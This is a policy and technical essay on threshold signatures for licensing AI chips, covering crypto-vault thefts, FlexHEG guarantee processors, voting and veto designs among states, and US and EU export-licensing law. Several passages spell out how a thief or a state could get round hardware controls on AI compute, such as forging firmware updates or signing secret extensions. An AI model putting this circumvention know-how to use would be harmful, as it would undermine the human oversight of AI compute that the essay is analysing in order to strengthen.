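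The attacker had made 864 signing attempts fail, and each failure leaked a little of the other participants' secret shares. The attacker combined three weaknesses, according to a follow-up report from THORChain (2026). Binance had fixed two of them in its original version of the software in 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain was still using an older copy, partly because each weakness seemed minor by itself.

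The failures looked like ordinary network trouble, but one participant caused far more than its share of them. THORChain now plans to monitor for this.

Vaults that used EdDSA signatures were not vulnerable to the attack. That is a reason to prefer a simpler protocol such as FROST where the chip can verify its signatures. THORChain is also considering a 2 of 2 multisignature for each vault, with a different threshold scheme protecting each key, so that a flaw in one scheme would not be enough to steal the vault's funds.

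Regulators could reduce the risk further by using separately written programs for the same protocol. If C tried to use a false proof during a TSSHOCK-style attack and only B's program checked it correctly, B would reject the proof and stop the setup. A mistake in the protocol's design would still affect all three programs.

### Chainflip, 2026: 100 key shares out of 150

White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that Chainflip, another exchange network, required 100 of its 150 validators to take part in each signature. This is the two-thirds rule Petrie suggests, with far more signers than any group of regulators would have. On 21 November 2026 an attacker collected enough shares to empty two vaults of about $12.6 million. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of 100 losing theirs would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰.

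The attacker registered as a prospective validator, which was enough to connect to the existing ones. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker then appears to have exploited a flaw in a networking library that the validator software used, and copied key shares from the validators' machines. Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step.

The network replaced its key every three days, but less than 20 hours passed between the attacker's first connection and the first theft. Chainflip activated new keys later that morning. Three hours after that, the attacker used the old key to take another 10.5 bitcoin that remained in the Bitcoin vault, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

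An automated monitor issued a warning eight minutes after the first theft. The monitor was still being tested and had raised false alarms before, so nobody had connected it to the emergency alerts. A team member raised the alarm 52 minutes after the warning.

Adding more validators with the same software would not have helped much, because they would have had the same flaw. If the 150 validators had been split equally among three networking libraries, a flaw in one library would have exposed about 50 shares, half the number needed to sign.

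Regulators could turn this into a purchasing rule. With a 6-of-9 scheme, no more than five regulators should depend on any one product, or a flaw in it could expose enough keys to forge a licence. The limit should be three if they also want to keep signing when a product failure takes all its users offline. With a 2-of-3 scheme, every regulator would need a different product. The rule should cover networking libraries as well as HSMs, although regulators may not know which libraries their suppliers use.

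### The thefts that a threshold prevents

These cases don't show how much safer a threshold is than a single key, because the attacker succeeded in all of them. Suppose 1,000 companies each require signatures from two of three keys to move money, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year. About 135 companies would lose exactly one key, and their money would be safe. About seven would lose at least two keys and could be robbed. If all 1,000 had relied on a single key, about 50 could have been robbed.

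The seven robberies would appear on public ledgers and probably in the news. The other 135 companies might replace the stolen key without telling anyone, or never learn that it was stolen. Someone who read only the incident reports would learn of the seven failures but not of the 43 robberies that the threshold prevented.

Ronin is a rare example of what the cases missing from the public record might look like, because its attackers already had four keys and still could not withdraw anything. If the DAO had revoked its permission in December 2021, they would have had to break into another organisation, and the public might never have heard about the first four keys.

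Measuring the benefit of multiple signers would require knowing how many wallets used each signing threshold, how much they held, and how often attackers obtained some of the keys but too few to sign. Even those figures would not transfer directly to chip licensing. They could also make high thresholds look more dangerous than they are, because an exchange with billions of dollars attracts better attackers than a small wallet does and may choose a higher threshold for that reason.

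We can learn more from the record about the methods capable attackers use to get past a threshold than about how often they succeed. The FBI blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for both the Ronin and Bybit thefts, and governments would also have reasons to want an AI chip regulator's keys.

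## FlexHEG: which states would sign rule changes for AI chips

In Petrie's licensing designs, regulators decide only whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would also let a group of states decide what a chip may do while it runs, and change those rules later. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything going to or from the AI chip passes through this processor. It can sign statements about what the AI chip has computed and, if its firmware contains rules, block work that breaks them. A rule might limit the computing used to train one model, or require safety tests during large training runs. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip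 by blowing fuses in it.

The idea came from the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) called for firmware rules that several parties would approve together and renew through regular broadcasts. ARIA, a British research agency, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Its premise is that AI may become as dangerous as nuclear technology. Rival states would then want limits on each other's AI development but might not trust any inspector to check compliance, so the device would check it instead.

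States could use FlexHEG only for verification. The device would then prove what a chip has done but could not stop the chip. If the device enforces rules, whoever can sign its firmware controls every chip that depends on it.

### Signatures that can change the list of signers

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give example code for a t of n rule, which they write as k of n. It is a multisignature. When new firmware arrives, the guarantee processor does the following:

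1. It hashes the firmware.
2. It looks up the name attached to each signature and skips any name that is not on its list of authorised signers.
3. It skips any signer it has already counted.
4. It checks the signature with that signer's public key and, if it is valid, counts the signer.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as it has counted t signers.

The third step compares names rather than keys, so if the list contained one public key under two names, that key's owner could supply two of the t signatures. TUF avoids this by counting each key only once.

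In FlexHEG, the states' signatures protect the firmware, whereas Petrie's 2024 design relies on the chip maker's signature alone. The factory still installs the first list of public keys, so the states would need to watch the devices being assembled. After that, an update can add a state, replace a leaked key or change the number of signatures required.

That last power makes a theft much harder to reverse. Suppose an update needs signatures from three of five states, and a thief has the keys of states A, B and C for one afternoon. The thief signs an update that removes all five states from the list, adds the thief's own key and sets the required number of signatures to one. Any device that installs this update will then accept updates signed with the thief's key alone and reject everything the five states sign. The states can still replace the stolen keys on other devices.

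The thief still has to get the update installed. A smuggler would install it willingly. An honest data centre might install it too, because the signatures are valid, and the update could then shut down all its chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. The higher requirement has to cover every full firmware update, not just those labelled as changes to the list, because new firmware can include new code for counting signatures. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, requiring four of the five states to sign instead of three would cut the annual chance of such a takeover from 0.12% to 0.003%.

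Dalrymple's original plan also limited what the legitimate signers could do. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asked for hardware that its owner could trust and that left no room for covert surveillance. The first rules would therefore have restricted all later ones. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, then write permanent code that enforced the definitions without mistakes. A simpler version would allow updates only to loosen the rules. That would protect owners from new restrictions, but someone who stole the signing keys could still remove existing ones.

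### Three blocs and a three-month deadline

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a basic arrangement in which certain states or groups of states, called approvers, must all sign any rule change. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the device then locks the chip. If the approvers cannot all agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

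Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a small group of major states or blocs with enough bargaining power to insist on a place, but do not say which ones. They suggest that smaller states could share a place. A larger group would be harder for any one interest to control, but it would take longer to agree, and the rules could be only as strict as the approver least worried about risk would accept.

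Suppose there are three approvers, blocs A, B and C. Any one of them can veto new rules. What else they can do depends on how many must sign an extension:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can stop all chips by refusing to sign | Who can secretly keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All three blocs together | Any one bloc |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Any one bloc | Only all three together |

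Extensions matter most if one bloc has found a way around the controls on its own chips. If all three blocs had to sign, that bloc could refuse, which would shut down its rivals' chips while it kept using its own. If only two of the three had to sign, it would need a second bloc to refuse as well. But two blocs could then threaten to let every chip stop unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this if the demands were for safer AI or a fairer division of its benefits.

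An extension does not help if C vetoes a security fix. If C has found a flaw that lets it bypass the rules on its own chips, A and B cannot install the fix without C's signature. They can only extend firmware they know is flawed or let all the chips stop.

A lost key causes a similar problem. If C loses its private key, the other two need C's signature on the update that would give C a new one. They can keep extending the old firmware but can never change it. If each key has a 5% annual risk of being lost, the chance that at least one bloc loses its key in a given year is 14.3%, the same as for the cryptologists' three trustees.

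The blocs could reduce this risk if each split its key among three of its offices and used a 2-of-3 threshold signature. With the same 5% risk for each office's share, the chance that at least one bloc can no longer sign falls to 2.2%. The chance that thieves can forge all three blocs' signatures falls from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 2.6 million.

### How one bloc could secretly keep the old rules

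Suppose version 7 of the firmware expires on 31 March. In early March, the blocs agree that a certain kind of training has become too dangerous, and all three sign version 8, which bans it. If one signature is enough for an extension, C can get around the ban:

1. C signs an extension of version 7 until 30 June and tells nobody.
2. It installs version 8 in the data centres that A and B know about.
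3. It loads the extension onto chips in another data centre and never gives them version 8.

The chips in the other data centre have valid firmware and cannot detect that version 8 exists. Rollback protection does not help, because it only stops a chip from going back to version 7 after installing version 8. In June C can sign another extension. A thief with one bloc's key could also sign extensions for a paying customer.

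C could also gain a few weeks by delaying the update and continuing the banned training until version 7 expires on 31 March. If A and B had already updated, their chips could not go back to version 7. A shorter lifetime would reduce this advantage but would give the blocs less time to resolve disagreements before chips began to stop.

Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures to prevent secret extensions, though this carries the risk of hostage-taking described above. The blocs could also ask for proof of which version every chip is running. C might then claim that the chips in the secret data centre had been lost in transit.

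Another option is to lock each bloc's private key inside a guarantee processor that will not sign conflicting updates. If C had already extended version 7 to June, its processor would not sign version 8, and A and B would notice the missing signature. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A strict version could delay urgent changes. If the blocs openly extended version 7 for three months and then discovered a new danger, their processors would not let them sign stricter rules until the extension ran out.

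This protection also fails if C has another copy of its key. According to Petrie and Aarne, proving that a state has not signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. A secret backup would provide no such evidence. If chips required a receipt from a public log like Sigstore's, C would at least be unable to hide an extension.

### Votes instead of vetoes

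The main alternative to requiring every approver is a vote, in which powerful states might have more votes than others. Even large companies might be able to negotiate a vote. A state can block new rules by itself if it has at least n − t + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − t, which is one too few. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, it can still pass when a state with 33 refuses.)

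Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to veto rule changes. Without a veto, a state could see a coalition pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by that state, either over a political dispute or to force a leading state to share its technology. There is no clear way to ensure that rules are neutral. But states might accept majority control as a safeguard against any one of them becoming too powerful, provided they were unsure which state that would be.

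Giving two states a veto can leave everyone else with no influence. Suppose a change needs 67 of 100 votes. A and B have 34 each, C has 20, and a bloc of smaller states has 12. Nothing can pass without both A and B, and their combined 68 votes are enough to pass anything, so the votes of C and the smaller states can never change the result.

If each bloc casts all its votes with a single key, a thief needs only the keys of A and B. At a 5% risk per key, the chance of stealing both is 0.25%, 400 times higher than if all four blocs had to sign. Raising the requirement to 75 votes would give the other blocs some influence, because A and B would then need either C or the smaller states, and a thief would need a third key. A and B could also divide their votes among several separately stored keys, even if they always voted the same way.

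### A fallback when the rules expire

Vetoes would be less dangerous if chips did not stop completely when their rules expired. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline ruleset, a small set of permitted uses that no later update can remove. They compare it to a bill of rights. A chip in a small cluster with a slow outside connection might be allowed to run anything. Larger clusters might be limited to AI models that an authority had approved as safe.

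This would partly answer NVIDIA's objection about CT scanners and air-traffic radar, since a dispute among states need not stop such equipment. It would also make majority voting more acceptable, because a state that disliked the new rules could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

If the fallback is permanent, the states also cannot fix a security flaw in it unless chip owners cooperate. Petrie and colleagues add that a model might turn out to be dangerous long after an authority approved it. A stolen approval key would be especially harmful here, because one use could give a dangerous model irrevocable permission to run.

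Some states might want a veto that can stop AI development. Aarne and Petrie present the argument that if AI could threaten everyone, its development should need the consent of all major parties. A state falling behind could use the veto to make the leading states slow down or share their technology. A veto would work best if the states could separate research chips from chips that run finished models, and let the chips running finished models continue under the baseline.

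The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar veto without any cryptography. Certain large training runs would need written approval from inspectors, and either side could withhold it. An inspector has to refuse openly, but if C's cryptographic signature does not arrive on 31 March, the other states may not know whether C has refused, lost its key or suffered an attack. An attacker could take C's signing office offline just before the deadline and let the others blame C.

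### A licence from any one state

FlexHEG devices could also require operating licences that expire unless a state renews them. To prevent a state from cutting off a customer for political reasons, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states. The customer's chips would then stop only if all of those states refused. Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring signatures from all or a majority of the states.

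With five states, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | States, or stolen keys, needed to issue a licence | States that must refuse to stop a customer's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, so if forging a licence takes one more key, causing a shutdown takes one fewer state. Adding independent states would help make both harder, as it does for regulators. For example, a 5 of 9 rule would do better than 3 of 5.

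Accepting a licence from any one of the five states protects best against abusive shutdowns and worst against theft. If each key has a 5% risk of being stolen in a year, thieves have a 22.6% chance of obtaining at least one. Any of the states could also deliberately license chips that the others considered smuggled, so the licence would restrain only people with no state behind them.

If all five states must sign the rules, chips with licences forged using a leaked key still have to obey them. A smuggler could run the chips but could not use them for training that the rules prohibited.

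This separation fails if licences are also used to enforce updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version a chip may use. If one state's licence is enough, a state that dislikes version 8 can keep issuing licences that accept version 7. It then has the same power as a bloc that can sign secret extensions. To prevent this, the minimum version should come from a separate file that needs more signatures than a licence.

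Each state can also protect its own licence key without giving the others a veto. If all five split their keys among three offices and require any two to sign, the chance that thieves can forge at least one state's licence falls from 22.6% to 3.6%. All five states would still have to refuse before a customer lost access. Splitting the keys would work only if the offices were independent, and it would not stop a government from ordering two of its own offices to sign.

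States could use different rules for different activities. One state's licence might be enough for ordinary use, while a very large training run might need approval from three of the five states. A thief with one key could not start such a run, but any three states could block a competitor's run by withholding approval. The risk of blocking would therefore remain for the training runs that states cared about most.

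### Doubts about enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie themselves think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules. They model two blocs that must decide whether to keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. Keeping it is worth 1 to each bloc and winning the race is worth W. Losing, or a catastrophe that harms both, is worth nothing. If d is the chance of catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning a race that avoids one, the defector can expect:

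W × (1 − d) × p

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state gains from breaking the agreement only if p is above 74%. With W = 2, it gains if p is above 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much states value winning.

Under verification alone, a bloc that detects cheating can immediately stop limiting its own AI development, which keeps the cheating bloc's advantage small. Enforced rules would prevent this, because lifting them requires every approver's signature. That requirement protects each bloc from the others, but it would also let the cheating bloc keep the others' limits in place by refusing to sign.

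The states would also have to trust the processor that counts their signatures. Ansari warns that this processor creates a single point of failure and says nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, each built by a different bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to bypass the rules, but a fault in either could stop the chip.

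FlexHEG would do nothing about chips that lacked the extra hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would replace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work.

Finding the other chips could be harder than controlling the new ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power. For known chips, they propose monitored buildings where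 an operator can cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power needs no signing key, but the state where the building stands could prevent it.

### Prototypes and alternatives

The goal in the 2024 memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Donors expected to provide $4.1 million for FlexHEG research, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). The largest recommended grants included $1.2 million for the engineering company Amodo Design and $1.3 million for two projects at Earendil. Longview Philanthropy later offered another $2 million to $10 million in its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which covered a wider range of chip controls, including prototypes and secure enclosures.

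There is still no public sign of a complete FlexHEG device. In April 2026, Ansari gave FlexHEG the same rating as Petrie's off-switches. Teams have worked on parts of the problem. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, discussed protecting hardware from attackers with physical access and included FlexHEG as one application. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against such attacks, possibly by states, among the open challenges.

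*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chips that run only individually approved work, possibly with FlexHEG. It warns that the approver might need considerable access to a developer's algorithms to understand what it was signing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler offline licences at the same time, so that governments have something to use sooner.

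Other researchers have tried to avoid a processor that rival states must all trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that data. The proposal is still conceptual, but its parts are established technologies or commercial hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another system, which could work with existing AI chips and does not rely on hardware signing keys as its only protection. These systems would help states detect a broken agreement, but no quorum could stop the chips by withholding a signature, so governments would have to decide how to respond.

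## Who could lawfully co-sign: export licences in the United States and the European Union

No law in the United States or the European Union makes anyone responsible for signing licences that let an AI chip run. Petrie leaves the choice of signers open because it depends on who regulates the chips. The closest existing model is export licensing, in which officials decide whether a company may send chips abroad. Export law already sets out whose approval counts, who only gives advice and who resolves disagreements. If a signing rule gave those officials different powers, it would change the law in practice without a vote in any legislature.

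An export licence also does less than a chip licence would, because it only permits a shipment, and the government has no technical way to stop the chips from running once they arrive. A company in Texas needs no federal licence to run chips it bought in Texas. Licensing every chip would therefore take new legislation, which could name new signers. A scheme for exported chips, however, could start from the present system.

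### How the United States decides on an export licence

The Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). President Clinton laid down the procedure in Executive Order 12981, printed in the Federal Register's *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The current regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, follow the same steps:

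1. Within 9 days of registering an application, BIS approves it, announces that it intends to refuse it, or refers it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application, but each can tell BIS which types it does not need to see.
2. Each reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and must give a legal basis for refusal. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
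3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair listens to them and then decides alone, within 14 days.
4. A department that disagrees with the chair has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries from the four departments decide by majority vote within 11 days.
5. A department that loses has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads, which also votes within 11 days.
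6. A department that loses again has 5 days to appeal to the President.

These periods add up to 90 days, the time limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. Time spent on some tasks, such as checking a foreign buyer, does not count toward the limit.

In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, says that about 1% of applications reach the committee and 5% to 10% of those go on to the assistant secretaries. Out of 10,000 applications, the chair would decide about 100 and the assistant secretaries would vote on 5 to 10. If the assistant secretaries tie, the chair's decision stands. The chair is a Commerce employee but is supposed to be neutral. For a few technologies, including communications satellites, the committee votes instead of the chair deciding.

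When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must write to the applicant within five days. The letter gives the legal basis, the name of an official who can discuss the case and, where national security permits, the reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and 45 days to appeal once the refusal is final.

Going to court is much harder. Clinton's order creates no right to judicial review, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers.

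### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to send chips like NVIDIA's H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips that are already on sale in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS statement that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

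An exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay US customers' orders and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS and the reviewing departments then judge each application. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

Before each shipment, an independent private laboratory in the United States has to confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. It can test a sample of its own choosing. The exporter cannot lawfully ship without this confirmation, so the laboratory in effect has a veto on that technical question. It has no say in whether the buyer is trustworthy or the sale is wise.

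None of the conditions listed in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) requires a tracker or a licence check on the chip.

### Chip security legislation in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would create the first such requirement, though it would require chips to be tracked rather than license their use. It is one of three chip bills in December's negotiated defence act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Until the act becomes law, Commerce does not have to write a rule on chip security mechanisms.

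The March committee version, as quoted by Rehman, directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the requirement "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. Those three would have a right to give their views, but they could not vote on the decision or veto it. If Commerce later decided the mechanism should include a signing key, that wording would not entitle the other departments to a share of the key.

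Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that it would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. A remote-access licence is closer to Petrie's idea than an export licence, because it concerns who uses a chip rather than where it goes.

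Congress could not easily become a co-signer. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself, and that both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the President. Letting a congressional committee block a chip licence by withholding its signature would probably violate the same principle.

### Commerce alone, with three offices

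The arrangement that best fits present law is for Commerce to split the licence key among its licensing office, its enforcement office and the Secretary's office, and require any two of the three to sign. The other departments would keep their rights to review and appeal, and Commerce would sign only after that process had finished. Commerce would still send refusal letters and be responsible for them.

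Splitting the key so that any two of the three offices could sign would stop a thief or corrupt official with only one share from issuing licences. It would not give an office the right to overrule the Secretary, because all three act on the Secretary's behalf. If two offices refused a lawful order to sign, the Secretary could replace the people who ran them. Replacing them would work only if the shares belonged to the offices. If an official left with the only copy of a share, both remaining offices would have to sign every licence.

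If a court or the President ordered Commerce to issue a licence, the Secretary would instruct the offices to sign. Withdrawing a licence is harder, whoever the signers are. By law, BIS can revoke an export licence without notice, and a licence that an exporter obtained with a false statement is void from the day BIS issued it. But a chip cannot detect that its licence has been revoked or is void, so it would keep running until the licence's allowance ran out, and then use any others its owner had saved.

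Commerce could limit this problem by signing small allowances. Export licences usually last four years, so if each chip licence lasted a week, one decision by Commerce would lead to about 200 signed files per chip. Commerce could withdraw its approval by not signing the next file.

### Commerce and the reviewing departments

A second option is to give Commerce, State, Defense and Energy a key each. Petrie's two-thirds rule would then require signatures from three of the four. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of forgery would be 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100. But the rule would also change which departments could get the licensing decisions they wanted.

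The table compares present law with two signing rules, assuming that each department signs only the licences it supports and that disputes end with the assistant secretaries' vote.

| Departments in favour | Present law | 3 of 4 | Commerce plus any one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and two others | Approved | Signed | Signed |
| Commerce and one other | Tie, so the chair's decision stands | Blocked | Signed |
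| Commerce alone | Refused | Blocked | Blocked |
| The other three | Approved | Signed | Blocked |
| Two others, without Commerce | Tie, so the chair's decision stands | Blocked | Blocked |

Under a 3-of-4 rule, any two departments could block a licence that the chair had approved, even though a tied vote would have left that approval in force. Making Commerce's signature compulsory would let the department ignore a 3–1 vote against it. Under a 2-of-4 rule, State and Defense could issue a licence by themselves before Commerce had decided anything.

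A 4-of-4 rule would give every department a veto. In 2021 Congress considered but did not pass an amendment that, in Kim's account, would have let a single agency's view dominate licensing decisions. Kim, who had just left the chair, defended the existing balance and said that most of the chair's decisions in recent years had reflected unanimous recommendations. Requiring all four signatures would use a technical setting to do much of what that amendment proposed.

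Routine cases would also cause trouble, because a department that doesn't respond is taken to consent under export law, but a chip would count its missing signature as a refusal. Even if Energy had told BIS that it did not need to see applications for AI chips, its computers would still have to sign every licence under 4 of 4. Under 3 of 4, if each department's signing system were down 5% of the time, independently of the others, the group would still be unable to sign for a total of about five days a year.

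It would also be unclear who was accountable for a refusal. If Defense and Energy did not sign, BIS would have sent no letter, so the applicant would have no decision to appeal and might not know which department was responsible. Regulators could fix this by requiring a department that withholds its signature to give written reasons by a deadline, as it must today when it recommends refusal.

Export law also has a procedure for resolving deadlocks. When a committee that reviews lists of foreign companies cannot reach a majority in time, the case moves up to the next level, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. There is no such procedure for a chip waiting for a third signature.

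The President has the final legal say and could approve a licence that three departments opposed, but the chip would still reject it until enough of them signed. The President could dismiss a secretary who refused to sign, but finding a willing successor might take days. A separate White House key that worked by itself would be faster, but it would remove the protection of requiring several signers. If that key also had a 5% chance of theft, the annual risk of forgery would rise from 0.048% to 5.05%, slightly higher than with one ordinary key.

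A safer rule would require a department to sign even if it loses an appeal. Its signature would then mean that the process had reached a lawful result, not that the department agreed with it. A court could also enforce this duty more easily than it could order a department to change its mind.

### An outside auditor who checks the record

The third arrangement adds an auditor from outside government, who would have to sign every licence. If the auditor could refuse for any reason, a private organisation would have a veto over national security decisions. US courts let private bodies help federal agencies only if the agency remains in control, and an arrangement with that veto would probably not meet this requirement.

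An auditor with a fixed list of things to check would stand a better chance, much like the laboratory in the January rule. For each batch of licences, it could confirm that:

- Commerce has approved this customer and has not revoked the approval
- each reviewing department supported the application, missed its deadline or lost its appeal
- the chips' identity numbers and total allowance are within the approved limits

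If all three are true, the auditor has to sign. If any is false, it has to tell Commerce and the applicant what is wrong, and either could ask a court to review a mistake. Commerce would still be responsible for refusing a customer, and the auditor would be responsible only for errors in its checks.

An auditor who can only check the record protects against forged approvals without gaining a say in policy. If a thief stole Commerce's key and tried to license 1,000 smuggled chips, the auditor would find no approval for them and would refuse to sign. But if a smuggler fooled all four departments with a front company, the paperwork would be in order and the auditor would have to sign. A Defense official with the power to judge the case might have spotted the front company, but could also have blocked an honest customer whom the other departments wanted to approve.

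To do this, the auditor needs to receive each department's decision directly rather than from a Commerce database that an intruder could alter. A signed statement from each department giving its final position, without its reasons, would be enough. Kim writes that the departments' discussions generally stay within the government, and that companies learn the result but not the details.

If a court or the President ordered Commerce to issue a licence, the order would become part of the record and the auditor would have to sign. After a revocation, the auditor would have to stop signing. The government would also need a replacement in case the auditor went bankrupt or its systems failed. Accepting a signature from either of two auditors would reduce the time with no auditor available from 5% to 0.25%, if their failures were independent. Thieves could then use either auditor's key, although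 they would still need Commerce's.

Regulators should avoid copying a weakness in the January rule. The laboratory cannot have a financial stake in the exporter, but Morgan Lewis advises companies to find a qualified laboratory early and budget for the tests. A laboratory that depends on repeat business from a few exporters has a reason not to disappoint them. An auditor of chip licences should work for the government or for a fund that all chip owners pay into, and chip owners should not be able to choose their auditor.

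### Four departments and one President

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS published the rule carrying out this policy 38 days later. Requiring signatures from all four of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would probably have been no more of a check on the President's decision than a single key, because he can give all four secretaries the same instruction and dismiss any who refuse.

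This is not a forgery or an abuse of the process, since the President is the final judge of licence disputes under Executive Order 12981 and can also amend the order. Whether it matters depends on what the regulators want from the threshold. Four departments with their own staff, buildings and computers can be independent enough to stop a thief or a bribed official. But a foreign government that feared a political shutdown of its chips would be right to count them as a single signer. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing had already denounced the three chip bills in July, and a vote among US departments would hardly reassure it.

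The fee also gives the government a financial interest in approving licences. On a $1 billion order, refusing the licence would cost the Treasury $250 million. Kim says Commerce's job is not to promote industry at the expense of national security, though it does advise the other departments on the economic effects of a refusal. Giving Defense or State a key would bring in a department with different priorities, but the President could still overrule it.

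### Chip makers as signers

Chip makers have a reason not to refuse licences besides the bad publicity that Petrie mentions. A maker that refused a large buyer could lose that buyer's next order to a competitor.

Chipmakers' interests could also lead them to refuse too many licences. Used chips compete with new ones, so a chipmaker whose signature is required could delay licences for second-hand chips and push their owners to upgrade. A slow server would have the same effect as an open refusal.

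The dispute over chip tracking suggests that regulators should be careful about relying on chip makers' public positions. One lawmaker, Bill Foster, recalls that NVIDIA privately called tracking feasible while its trade association cast doubt on it. Newsroom America reports that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about it. If Foster is right, regulators who asked the industry whether a check was practical would have got a misleading answer.

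There is a reasonable case for giving makers a smaller part. They know which identity numbers belong to genuine chips and which chips they have replaced under warranty, so they could catch requests for chips that do not exist. They can give the auditor that information without holding a licence key. A maker already controls the firmware key. If it also held a share of the licence key under a 2 of 3 rule, anyone who broke into the company would need only one more share to forge a licence.

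### Why a two-thirds rule would not fit the European Union

EU Regulation 2021/821 sets common rules for exporting dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, but national authorities grant the individual licences. The authority in the country where the exporter is based normally decides. For a German company, that is BAFA, the German export office. The European Commission does not issue these licences, and the member states do not vote on them.

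Other countries have some influence. If the goods are in France when the German company applies, BAFA must consult the French authority for most destinations. France has 10 working days to object, though it can ask for more time, and its objection is binding. If it does not reply in time, it is treated as having no objection, just as a US department is. A country that sees a threat to its essential security interests can also ask Germany to refuse a licence. Germany must consult that country but can then grant the licence anyway.

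A two-thirds rule among the 27 member states would require 18 signatures. Ten countries could block a licence that Germany had lawfully granted, even if the goods had never left Germany, and eighteen others could issue a licence that Germany had refused. Making Germany's signature compulsory would prevent other countries from overriding its refusal, but ten countries could still block a licence it had granted.

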